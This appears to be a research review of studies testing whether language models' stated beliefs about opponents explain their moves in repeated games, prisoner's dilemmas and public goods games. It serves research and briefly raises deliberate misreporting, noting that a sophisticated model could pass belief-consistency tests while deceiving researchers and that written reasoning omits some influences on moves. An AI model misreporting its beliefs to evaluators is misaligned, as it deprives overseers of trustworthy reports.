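Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had several models play ten-round games against one another and against simple programs. One game was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players earn points only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. If both chose football, GPT-4 earned 10 points and its partner 7. If both chose ballet, GPT-4 earned 7 and its partner 10. The best move depends on what the partner will do, so a player who ignores her prediction loses points.

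GPT-4's partner was a program that alternated between the two options, starting with football, the one that gave GPT-4 more points. People often settle into this pattern. GPT-4 chose football in every round, so the two matched in only five rounds and GPT-4 earned 50 of a possible 85 points.

GPT-4 could predict its partner's pattern of moves but failed to follow it. When Akata and colleagues asked it, as a player, to predict the partner's next move, its predictions were correct from round 5 onwards. When they presented the game as one between two other players, its predictions were correct from round 3. A player who acted on correct predictions from round 5 would have switched to ballet in rounds 6, 8 and 10 and earned 71 points.

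Refusing to switch could be a strategy to get the partner to give in. But that strategy has no use in the last round, and Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4 did not adjust its play there. It also failed to alternate when they renamed or reordered the options, changed the payoffs, or presented the game as a story about a cooking competition.

### Asking for the prediction first

Akata and colleagues then had GPT-4 predict its partner's move and think through the outcomes before choosing, which they call social chain-of-thought prompting. With this prompt, GPT-4 alternated from round 5 onwards, matched its partner in eight rounds and earned 71 points.

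They also had 195 people play both the Battle of the Sexes and a prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4, with or without this prompt. Participants didn't know whether they were facing a human or a machine. In the Battle of the Sexes, the predict-first version matched its human partners' choices more often, and those partners scored higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt slightly raised joint cooperation but had no detectable effect on people's scores. Participants were also more likely to take the predict-first version for a human.

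Asking a model to predict what others will do before it moves is useful for improving play, but it is a poor way to measure the model's usual behavior, because making the prediction can change the move. A researcher who wants to know why a model defects in ordinary use has to ask for the prediction and the move separately. This doesn't apply to a model that writes out predictions before moving without being prompted, since predicting is already part of its ordinary play.

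### What newer models infer, say and do

Models newer than GPT-4 (2023) could have closed the gap it showed. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looked for the gap in three newer models with public weights, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the main game, a model repeatedly chose A or B against an opponent who picked A with a fixed probability unknown to the model. The payoffs differed from game to game. The models also played a form of poker and a party game about a hidden impostor.

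Sobotka and colleagues measured a model's belief about its opponent in two ways. For the verbal belief, they added a question after the game's history asking the model to write down the opponent's move probabilities. For the internal belief, they trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations, to estimate the opponent's true move probabilities just before the model chose. They trained the probe on 2,600 games and tested it on separate games.

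The internal beliefs were more accurate than the verbal ones in four of the five comparisons across the three games. Verbal beliefs sometimes did little better than a constant guess. Sobotka and colleagues call this the observation-belief gap and conclude that models form better beliefs than they report.

The probe, however, could learn from its training games how the experimenters drew the opponents, which nobody told the model. Sobotka and colleagues made every probability of choosing A equally likely, so if an opponent has chosen A in all three rounds so far, the best estimate is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80 percent. A model that doesn't know this may reasonably report 100 percent. A formula trained on the raw history alone also did nearly as well as the probe at this task. The evidence that the model itself computes a quantity is better for those that take real calculation, such as the game's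 equilibrium. There the probe did better than chance and the formula did not, so the model must have done some of the calculation.

When the two described types of opponent differed in a single probability, probes of the larger models' internal beliefs identified the opponent's type in more than 75 percent of games. Accuracy fell below 65 percent when each type had different probabilities for two kinds of round. Guessing would give 50 percent. The beliefs also responded less and less to new evidence as games went on, so those from late in a long game are less reliable.

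Llama 3.1 70B earned 34 percent of the difference between random and perfect play, while Sobotka and colleagues calculate that a best reply to its internal belief would have earned more than 97 percent. Across the three models, best replies to internal beliefs would have earned more than the models' actual choices in about 95 percent of games. This figure overstates how often the models chose badly, because the comparison uses a model's whole distribution of choices, so a model falls short if it gives the worse option even a small probability. But the conclusion was the same when they used only the model's most likely choice, and again when they used verbal beliefs.

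Some of Llama's bad choices came from a preference for the letter A, not from its beliefs. Llama often chose the best reply to its internal belief with a probability above 0.9 when that option was called A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when it was called B. The preference for A persisted when B was listed first. In a prisoner's dilemma where A means defect, this preference would look like unwillingness to cooperate.

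Sobotka and colleagues also altered activations to shift them towards the belief that the opponent followed a different strategy. In the matrix games, this moved choices in the expected direction in around 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance, so the internal belief influenced the move only weakly. Writing the internal belief into the prompt changed choices much more but did not reliably raise payoffs. GPT-4's improvement after predicting first may therefore not carry over to other models and games.

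Sobotka and colleagues tested only the stated beliefs of commercial models, because outsiders cannot read those models' activations. With two options, following its own stated belief would have earned GPT-5.4 mini more in only 8.5 percent of games. With three options, this rose to 28.1 percent, roughly comparable to the mismatch rate of 31 percent or more among people in three-option games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason in writing before they answer, stated more accurate beliefs in most tasks and showed little of the letter bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its beliefs about the opponent while reasoning, so in effect it predicted first without being prompted to. The payoff comparison covers only GPT-5.4 mini, so it does not show how often the reasoning models act against their stated beliefs.

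### Beliefs inside a reasoning trace

A written reasoning trace lets researchers see when a belief forms. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied a small model, with 14 billion parameters, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The model played 250 games of thirty rounds, 50 against each of five fixed strategies. Each prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70 percent chance that the game would continue.

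They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions: which of the five strategies its opponent was using, and whether the model itself would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer.

| Opponent | Correctly identified after reasoning | Best move before reasoning | Best move after reasoning | Point in the trace where the belief settled |
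|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 96% | 34% | 94% | 29% |
| Always cooperates | 88% | 27% | 83% | 40% |
| Random | 26% | 32% | 87% | 67% |
| Grim | 21% | 41% | 88% | 82% |
| Tit-for-tat | 51% | 71% | 35% | 88% |

The middle columns give the average probability of the best move, and the last column gives a median. The model typically settled on a move only 98 percent of the way through. For every opponent, changes in belief also predicted later changes in the intended move better than the reverse. This suggests the model's predictions were not just justifications for a move it had already chosen. But the prompt instructed the model to think about what its opponent was likely to do and which action would serve it best, so this order came partly from the instructions.

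The table also shows that a good move is weak evidence of a good prediction. The model seldom recognised the random opponent. It still usually made the best reply, which is to defect, because it tended to defect whenever it was unsure.

That habit worked badly against tit-for-tat. When the model defected, tit-for-tat defected back, and as mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly identified its opponent as one that always defects and kept defecting itself. In 94.6 percent of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with a wrong identification, the model had identified the strategy correctly earlier in the same trace and then changed its answer. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because after ten rounds of mutual defection the visible history is the same whether the opponent plays tit-for-tat or always defects.

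The written reasoning was also incomplete. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube used a method that lists the words a model's activations make it likely to say next or later. In 74 percent of rounds, words for exploitation appeared on these lists but not in the written reasoning. This count is lenient because it includes any word among the top 20 candidates, but the result is a reason not to treat the written reasoning as a full record of what influenced a move.

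### Stated beliefs about people and role-played behaviour

Some researchers have language models play people in simulations, in place of human participants. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, checked whether models behave as they say such people would. They tested Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model first said how traits such as age, education or openness to experience affect how much an investor sends in a trust game. It then played 50 invented people, each as an investor with $10.

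Mannekote and colleagues ranked the values of each trait by how much each model expected people with that value to send, and compared this ranking with the one from the role-play. When they asked for dollar amounts, the median rank correlation was 0.83 for one model, 0.50 for another and zero for the third. These medians are crude, because a trait with two values, such as being a US citizen or not, can only produce a correlation of 1 or −1. The models also expected traits to explain much more of the variation in transfers than the traits actually did. Explaining the rules of the game before asking did not improve the match.

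Putting a model's own beliefs into the role-play prompt made some models more consistent, while beliefs the researchers imposed tended to make them less consistent. A simulated defection is therefore poor evidence of what the model believes about the kind of person it is role-playing. But these beliefs are about the player, not about what a co-player will do.

### A test that does not assume what the model wants

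To decide whether a move fits a prediction, a researcher normally has to assume what the player is trying to achieve. Yamin and colleagues avoid this assumption, which is hard to justify for a model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect many cases with outcomes that the researcher knows and the model does not.
2. Describe each case to the model and ask for the probability of the outcome.
3. In a separate conversation, give the same description and ask for a decision.
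4. Compare the stated probabilities, decisions and outcomes across all cases.

The sufficiency test checks whether a model's decision helps predict the outcome once its stated probability is known. Suppose a model gives each of 100 partners a 60 percent chance of cooperating, and 60 of them do. The model cooperates with 50 and defects against the other 50. If its stated probability reflects everything it has inferred about these partners, about 30 in each group should cooperate. If 40 of those it cooperated with and 20 of the others cooperate, its choices separated the partners better than its stated probability did, so something besides the stated belief guided them.

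This works for any preferences that depend only on the move and the outcome. A selfish player and an altruist may choose differently when both predict a 60 percent chance of cooperation, because their preferences differ. But each treats all the 60 percent cases alike, apart from random variation, which is unrelated to whether the other player cooperates.

The monotonicity test asks whether choices shift steadily as the stated probability rises. For each action a, let dₐ be how much better that action is for the player if the outcome happens than if it doesn't, and let qₐ(p) be how often the player chooses it at a stated probability p. Then there must be some set of values d for which

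Σ qₐ(p) dₐ ≤ Σ qₐ(p′) dₐ whenever p < p′.

With only two actions, the share choosing one of them must either never fall or never rise as p increases. The inequity-averse player from the first section, who cooperates more as she grows more optimistic, and the altruist from that section, who cooperates less, both meet this condition. A player whose cooperation rises, falls and rises again violates it.

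Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of some roughly rational decision-maker who holds the stated beliefs. Passing only one is not enough; for example, a model that chose at random and reported random numbers would pass the sufficiency test.

They applied the tests to medical diagnosis, not to games. Language models estimated the probability of a condition and, separately, diagnosed it, ruled it out or declined to decide. Two of the four tasks used real records on heart disease and diabetes. The other two used an expert's statistical models of fever and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, and each language model answered every case five times.

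| Model | Drop in prediction error when the decision is added | 95% range | Tasks with a clearly steady shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3 to 8.5% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2 to 13.5% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8 to 15.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1 to 24.3% | 2 of 4 |

Every model failed the sufficiency test on every task. The second column shows the size of each failure, measured by how much adding the decision to the stated probability improves prediction of the outcome. The monotonicity results were better. Choices shifted clearly and steadily in nine of the 16 model-task combinations and were compatible with a steady shift in six more. Only Llama-4 Scout on fever clearly violated monotonicity.

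Yamin and colleagues consider the discrepancies small for the strongest models. In the example with 100 partners, a split of 40 and 20 cooperators would reduce the prediction error by about 17 percent, close to Llama's figure. A reduction of 5 percent corresponds to roughly 35 and 25. The model would then cooperate with partners who cooperate 70 percent of the time and defect against those who cooperate 50 percent of the time, while reporting 60 percent for all of them. That discrepancy is modest for a model assisting a doctor, but enough to mislead a researcher trying to explain individual defections.

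A model can fail the sufficiency test without hiding anything. If its stated probabilities are rounded or contain random error, its decisions will carry extra information even when it reports as well as it can.

### From a diagnosis to a partner's move

In a cooperation game, the outcome would be whether the partner cooperates, and the case would be whatever the model knows about the partner, such as a record of past moves. A researcher could take a few hundred recorded players, ask the model how likely each is to cooperate next, have it play against them in separate conversations, and apply both tests to the results.

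The partners' moves should come from recordings. If a model plays against a copy of itself, its own choice is evidence about the copy's choice, so the sufficiency test could fail even if the model reported its belief honestly.

The test also cannot distinguish retaliation from an unreported belief, because it assumes that preferences depend only on the move and the outcome, not on the description of the case. A model might defect against anyone who has defected before, whatever it expects them to do next. Past defectors are probably also less likely to cooperate, so the model's choices would carry information about the outcome beyond its stated belief. Using records of how partners treated other people would reduce the problem, though a model may also punish on others' behalf.

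The tests are also uninformative about a model that always defects. Because its move never varies, it passes the sufficiency test whatever it reports. The researcher needs payoffs at which the model sometimes cooperates, or a game like the Battle of the Sexes.

The tests check the order of the stated probabilities but not their level, which is their most serious limit for studies of pessimism. A model that always reports half the probability it acts on passes both tests, because the halved numbers still rank the partners correctly, and its defections would then look like pessimism. To help with this, the researcher could use a third conversation to give the model the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak list of choices between a bet on the partner's cooperation and a lottery. The odds at which the model switches show the probability it acts on, provided that it prefers winning to losing. This assumption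 is weaker than assuming that it cares only about its own payoff.

### When a stated prediction can serve as evidence

A stated prediction is reasonable evidence of what a model can work out about its partner, though the model may be able to work out more than it states. GPT-4 correctly predicted the alternating partner's moves, which ruled out the explanation that it had not noticed the pattern.

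To explain a model's move by its stated prediction, a researcher should elicit the two in separate conversations with the same description of the game, average several reports of the prediction, and swap the option labels to cancel out any preference for a letter. She should also show that the model's choices in that kind of game follow its stated beliefs closely enough to support the explanation. Results from medical tasks or another model cannot replace this check, because the gap between stated beliefs and choices varied so much between models, tasks and even numbers of options. If a model passes the check, reports a low chance of cooperation and defects, pessimism is a plausible explanation. This does not show whether the model would cooperate with a partner it thought more likely to cooperate.

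If a model reasons in writing before it moves, the prediction in its reasoning is part of how it chooses its move. A researcher can test the prediction's influence by replacing it with a different one and seeing whether the move changes. This is equivalent to an experimenter changing participants' beliefs in the human experiments, but it is much easier to do with a model.

None of these checks protects against a model that misreports on purpose. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass their tests while deceiving the researcher. A model's stated prediction should carry little weight when the model might gain from appearing pessimistic, for instance because it has defected and will have to explain why.

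## Separating pessimism from unwillingness in language-model defection

A model that predicts defection and then defects may be pessimistic about others, or it might have defected even if it had expected cooperation. The Zurich public goods experiment distinguished these two kinds of player by combining their predictions with a table of conditional choices. The same design works for language models.

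### Three questions and an invented example

The researcher asks a model three questions about the same one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each in separate conversations:

1. How likely is the partner to cooperate?
2. What does the model play if the partner is certain to cooperate, and what does it play if the partner is certain to defect?
3. What does the model play if it knows nothing about the partner's move?

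The figures below are invented. For simplicity, each prediction is just "cooperate" or "defect".

| Model | Trials in which it predicts cooperation | Cooperates when it expects cooperation | Cooperates when it expects defection | Cooperates overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| B | 20% | 90% | 10% | 26% |
| C | 80% | 30% | 10% | 26% |

The last column follows from the others. Model A cooperates in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 of trials, B in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and C in 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26.

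An observer who sees only the moves cannot tell B from C. B defects more often than A because it is more pessimistic. It responds to its predictions exactly as A does, so it would cooperate 74 percent of the time if it were as hopeful as A. C is as hopeful as A but defects more often because it is less willing to cooperate with a cooperator. Even if C were certain that its partner would cooperate, it would cooperate only 30 percent of the time.

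When a model is both pessimistic and unwilling, the share of defection attributed to each cause depends on the order in which they are applied. Suppose model D has B's predictions and C's responses, so it cooperates in 14 percent of trials, 60 points less than A. Giving A the pessimistic predictions first lowers its rate by 48 points, and then giving it the unwilling responses lowers it by another 12. In the opposite order, the responses account for 48 points and the predictions for 12. The order matters because pessimism lowers cooperation much more in a model that acts on its predictions than in one that defects almost regardless of them. A researcher can report both orders, or average them and attribute 30 points to each cause.

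The third question is a check on the other two. If B cooperated in 60 percent of ordinary trials instead of 26 percent, its stated predictions and conditional choices would not describe how it plays, and the researcher should not use them to explain its defections.

Real models usually state a probability, which makes the second question harder. The inequity-averse player from the first section cooperates with a certain cooperator, defects against a certain defector, and otherwise cooperates only if she believes the chance that her partner will cooperate is above 0.8. If she always predicts 0.7, the formula above gives a cooperation rate of 70 percent, but she never cooperates. The researcher should therefore also ask for the model's move at intermediate probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance that the partner cooperates.

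### Predictions and conditional moves in a sequential dilemma

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing study. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play sequential prisoner's dilemmas with six sets of payoffs, 50 times each. In a single answer, the model gave its first move, its reply to cooperation, its reply to defection, and what it expected the other participant to do in the same three situations. They repeated the test with o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models from 2025 that reason before answering. Their human data come from an earlier experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger with 112 people.

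| Average over six sets of payoffs | Humans | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated as first mover | 30% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Repaid cooperation | 31% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Cooperated after a defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected cooperation from a first mover | 33% | 53% | 11% | 18% |
| Expected a partner to repay cooperation | 28% | 67% | 6% | 14% |
| Expected cooperation after a defection | 11% | 33% | 5% | 12% |

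The two reasoning models are both pessimistic and unwilling to cooperate. Given the expectations they reported, defecting was the more profitable first move in all six games, so pessimism is enough to explain their first-move defections. It cannot explain their second moves, because they kept the money 99 percent of the time when they already knew that the partner had cooperated.

GPT-4o cooperated even when its own predictions implied that defecting would earn more. In the game with the weakest reward for cooperation, each player earned 45 points for mutual cooperation and 15 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 90 and a lone cooperator 10. GPT-4o predicted that 63 percent of partners would cooperate if it cooperated first and 32 percent would cooperate if it defected. A first mover with those beliefs would expect about 32 points from cooperating and 39 from defecting, yet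 GPT-4o cooperated in 94 percent of trials.

Lu and colleagues also used the stated beliefs to estimate GPT-4o's preferences with a utility function that includes Fehr and Schmidt's two weights. The estimated weight on dislike of being ahead is 0.61, compared with 0.24 for the human participants. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a second mover repays cooperation in all six games if this weight is at least 0.56, so the estimate fits GPT-4o's replies. Lu and colleagues treat the estimate only as a compact summary of the model's choices.

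They describe the gap between GPT-4o's own cooperation and the lower rate it expects from others as a belief-action inconsistency. But it is not inconsistent for a player to cooperate while expecting strangers to cooperate less than she does. The gap does show that GPT-4o's predictions did not simply copy its own moves.

The study has two limits as a test of pessimism. The model gave its predictions and moves in the same answer, so either could have influenced the other. Also, a first move in a sequential game can influence the other player's reply, so it is not the uninformed move that the third question requires. The formula from the invented example, applied to these averages, predicts that GPT-4o would cooperate 53 percent of the time in a simultaneous game, but Lu and colleagues did not run one.

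The conditional moves also depend on the instructions. Given the exact instructions the human participants had read, GPT-4o often cooperated even after its partner defected. Changing the value of a point from 50 cents to 5,000 dollars had no effect.

### A contribution table without the predictions

Teo (2026), in the single-author working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, asks language models for conditional contributions. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters played a ten-round public goods game with the Zurich payoffs. In separate conversations, three of the models were told that the others would each contribute a given amount, from 0 to 20 tokens in steps of two, and chose their own contribution. Each model made this choice 20 times per amount.

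The largest model responded most to others' contributions. It contributed 0.47 to 0.70 more tokens for each extra token from the others, depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. The slope was 0.12 to 0.23 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.25 to 0.34 for the 7-billion-parameter model, though the estimates for the 7-billion-parameter model are too imprecise to rule out a slope of zero. Participants in Zurich had an average slope of 0.425, so the largest model was about as responsive as a typical person or somewhat more so.

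The conditional question was hypothetical, and the prompt described a ten-round game with the same partners throughout. A model might therefore match a high contribution to keep the others contributing. The Zurich tables were for a one-shot game, which ruled out that motive.

When copies of the models played all ten rounds together, average contributions rose slightly, whereas human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Teo concludes that the models do not revise their beliefs as the game goes on. But contributions can also stay stable when players revise their beliefs every round. For example, a player who gives 3.44 tokens plus 0.57 for each token she expects the others to give on average will stay at 8 tokens if the others also give 8, however quickly she updates, because her expectations are correct.

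A model's predictions about the other players would settle whether it defects out of pessimism or unwillingness. Teo's appendix includes a prompt that shows a model the earlier rounds and asks what the others will contribute on average in the next one, but the draft reports no answers, so readers can't compare the model's predictions with what the others contributed.

Researchers can also infer optimism from choices in many games instead of asking about beliefs. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on the 121 two-player games from an earlier experiment at a Barcelona games festival. That experiment classed 20 percent of people as optimists, who choose as if the partner will cooperate, and 21 percent as pessimists, who guard against the worst outcome. Mistral's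 choices resembled the optimists', and Qwen's followed the standard prediction for selfish players.

Selfish optimists and selfish pessimists both defect in a prisoner's dilemma, so the difference between them cannot explain defection there. They can behave differently in games such as the stag hunt, where the best response to a cooperator is to cooperate. If mutual cooperation pays 10, cooperating alone pays nothing and defecting always pays 5, a selfish player cooperates when she thinks the chance that the other player will cooperate is above one half. A stag hunt can therefore reveal pessimism in a model that is unwilling to give up any of its own payoff, although the model may also defect out of caution.

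### Contributions that no prediction can explain

A researcher can sometimes rule out beliefs about others by choosing a situation in which they make no difference. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does this with a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collects 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all remaining money with a probability the players know. When that probability is zero, contributing costs money and protects nobody, whatever the others do.

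Each of five models played against copies of itself. The table shows the average total contribution per player when the risk was zero. An equal share of the target would be 20.

| Prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-235B | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 37.4 |
| Neutral wording | 18.0 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 18.1 | 39.8 |
| Neutral wording, only own payoff matters | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 36.7 |

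The original prompt does not state the player's goal. Adding one paragraph nearly eliminated zero-risk contributions by two models and cut those of a third by about three quarters. A model's willingness to cooperate therefore depends partly on its prompt, so all three questions in the procedure need the same statement of the player's goal.

Four of the five models contributed about an equal share whether the chance of catastrophe was 10 or 90 percent. In separate conversations, Huynh and colleagues asked the models which plan paid more on average: contributing 2 every round and reaching the target, or contributing nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk rose, but their contributions hardly changed.

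This looks like a failure to act on knowledge, but a very cautious player could give the same answers and still pay for safety at low risk. Each plan came with its outcome, so the models could compare payoffs without having to predict what anyone else would do, which means this also isn't a belief-action gap in the sense used for people.

The clearest defections in the study came from Qwen3-235B. In games against copies of itself, nearly every player contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, and 95 percent contributed nothing in the last. The groups usually had 108 units before the final round, so they would have exactly reached the target if every player had contributed 2 units again.

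It is possible to work out how pessimistic a selfish player would have to be to do this. She has 22 units left. If she contributes 2 and the other five do the same, she keeps 20. If she contributes and they fall short, or if she contributes nothing, the catastrophe strikes with probability p. Assuming that nobody gives more than 2, she should contribute if the probability that all five others will do so is above

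(1 − p)/(10p).

This threshold is 90 percent when the risk is 10 percent, 10 percent when the risk is 50 percent, and 1.1 percent when the risk is 90 percent. Modest pessimism can therefore explain a final-round defection at low risk, but at high risk pessimism can explain it only if the player is almost certain that someone else will let the group down.

Qwen3-235B also skipped its last contribution when playing with five scripted partners who had contributed 2 in every round. After that record, it is hard to believe that the model was nearly certain they would not contribute enough. It may have been unwilling to cooperate, but it may also have miscounted, since the prompt did not show the running total, or it may tend to stop contributing in final rounds. When Huynh and colleagues removed two hints about equal shares from the prompt, the model's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7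 units and its groups reached the target. They did not ask the model what it expected the others to do. Asking this before the final round would have tested the pessimistic explanation directly.

### Cooperation with a similar partner

The three questions assume that the partner's move does not depend on the model's own. That assumption fails when a model plays against a copy of itself or another model that reasons in much the same way.

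Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the cooperator earned nothing. The researchers instructed the models to maximise their own points. In some conversations they also gave the models a score from 0 to 100 percent for how similarly the two players reason and reach conclusions. Each model made ten decisions at each score.

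Without a similarity score, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, mixed its moves. Six of the eight newer models went from full defection at a score of 0 percent to full cooperation at 100 percent, with most of the change occurring by 60 to 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent but not at all at higher scores.

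The six models probably did not become more generous. A second language model classified the reasons they wrote down. Maximising one's own payoff was prominent throughout, and concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. At high scores, the models increasingly reasoned that a similar partner would make the same decision, so cooperating would earn 2 points and defecting 1.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory treats one's own choice as evidence about the partner's, so it recommends cooperating with a close enough copy. Causal decision theory considers only the choice's effects, and it recommends defecting because a simultaneous move cannot affect what the partner does. Some of the written reasoning, notably GPT-5.4 mini's, treated the partner as a separate player whose decision the model could not influence.

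The procedure fails for a model that cooperates with its copy to earn more points. The model defects against a partner certain to cooperate, because 3 points is more than 2, and also against a partner certain to defect. From the first two questions, we would therefore predict that it never cooperates, but in the third it always cooperates with its copy. Fixing the partner's move in the second question removes the link between the two moves, which was the model's only reason to cooperate.

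A single prediction is also misleading when a model plays against a copy of itself. A model that has decided to defect will predict that its copy defects too. The researcher would then classify the model as pessimistic, although it may be sure that the copy would have cooperated if the model had.

### Two predictions instead of one

To measure a belief of this kind, the researcher has to ask how likely the partner is to cooperate if the model cooperates (c) and if the model defects (d). In the game that Kundu and colleagues used, cooperating earns 2c points on average and defecting earns 1 + 2d, so cooperating goes with higher earnings only if c exceeds d by more than 0.5.

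The three models in this table are invented.

| Partner cooperates if the model cooperates | Partner cooperates if the model defects | Points from cooperating | Points from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

If each model is equally likely to make either move, all three will answer "50 percent" to the ordinary belief question, but only the third has a selfish reason to cooperate. People who project their own choice onto strangers seldom have such a strong reason. With the uniform prior used earlier for human players, c is 67 percent and d is 33 percent, and that gap is too small to make cooperation the better choice for a selfish player in this game.

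The similarity score cannot replace the two predictions, because models interpreted it differently. Most often, they took it as the probability that the partner would make the same move and assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. A score of X then means that c is X and d is zero, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff when X is above 50 percent. In a few cases, models assumed that a partner who did not make the same move would make the opposite one. Then d is 1 − X, and cooperating has the higher expected payoff only when X is above 75 percent. A model that defects at a score of 65 percent may therefore be acting on its beliefs or against them, depending on how it interpreted the score.

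There is good evidence that some of the models calculated in this way. When Kundu and colleagues made a partner's cooperation worth 3 more points, the theoretical threshold fell from 50 to 20 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 reached nearly full cooperation at scores between 10 and 30 percent. But only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded a score described as coming from random die rolls or coin tosses, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100 percent. A high score may have encouraged the other models to cooperate without changing what they expected from the partner.

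In another experiment, recent models read each other's answers and reasoning on a set of questions and rated how similar they were. They later played the dilemma knowing only the resulting score. The average payoff was 1.02 points, barely above mutual defection, when the score was based on how often their answers to a very hard exam agreed, and 1.62 when it was based on the models' own ratings for the same exam. These ratings are judgements about the partner and clearly influenced play, but they are not predictions of its move.

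Asking for two predictions also helps to interpret a model that defects against its copy. If the model reports a c of 90 percent and a d of 10 percent and still defects, it is not pessimistic about how the partner would respond to its choice. It either treats the partner's decision as already settled or fails to act on its beliefs. The conditional moves help to test the first possibility, because a selfish model that reasons causally will also defect against a partner that is certain to cooperate. If the model cooperates with such a partner, its defection against the copy needs another explanation.

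### Parts of the procedure that these studies leave out

The table shows which measurements each study reports for cooperation games.

| Study | Prediction of the partner's move | Choice at each partner move | Choice without knowing the partner's move | Separate prediction for each own move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | yes | yes | only as first mover in a sequential game | yes, but the partner sees the move |
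| Teo | prompt only, no results | yes, hypothetical | yes | no |
| Cera Palatsi and colleagues | no | no | yes | no |
| Huynh and colleagues | no | only through scripted partners | yes | no |
| Kundu and colleagues | no | no | yes | no |

None of these studies has asked the same model all three questions about a simultaneous dilemma in separate conversations, so none has split a model's defections into a part due to pessimism and a part due to unwillingness. None has checked whether a model's predictions and conditional choices together reproduce its ordinary rate of cooperation, or asked for the two predictions in a simultaneous game, where a difference between them would show how far a model expects its partner to decide as it does. GPT-4o was able to answer questions in this form, expecting 67 percent cooperation after its own cooperation and 33 percent after its own defection, but in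 that game the partner could react to its move.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the most recent models. The studies report predictions about partners in cooperation games only for GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, all released by 2025. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have stated beliefs about opponents' moves, but in games that did not test willingness to cooperate. The studies therefore lack the predictions needed to interpret the newer models' defections in the one-shot dilemma. Those models were also told to maximise their own points, which is reason enough for a selfish player to defect, so their defections do not show how willing they would be to cooperate under a prompt that set no goal.
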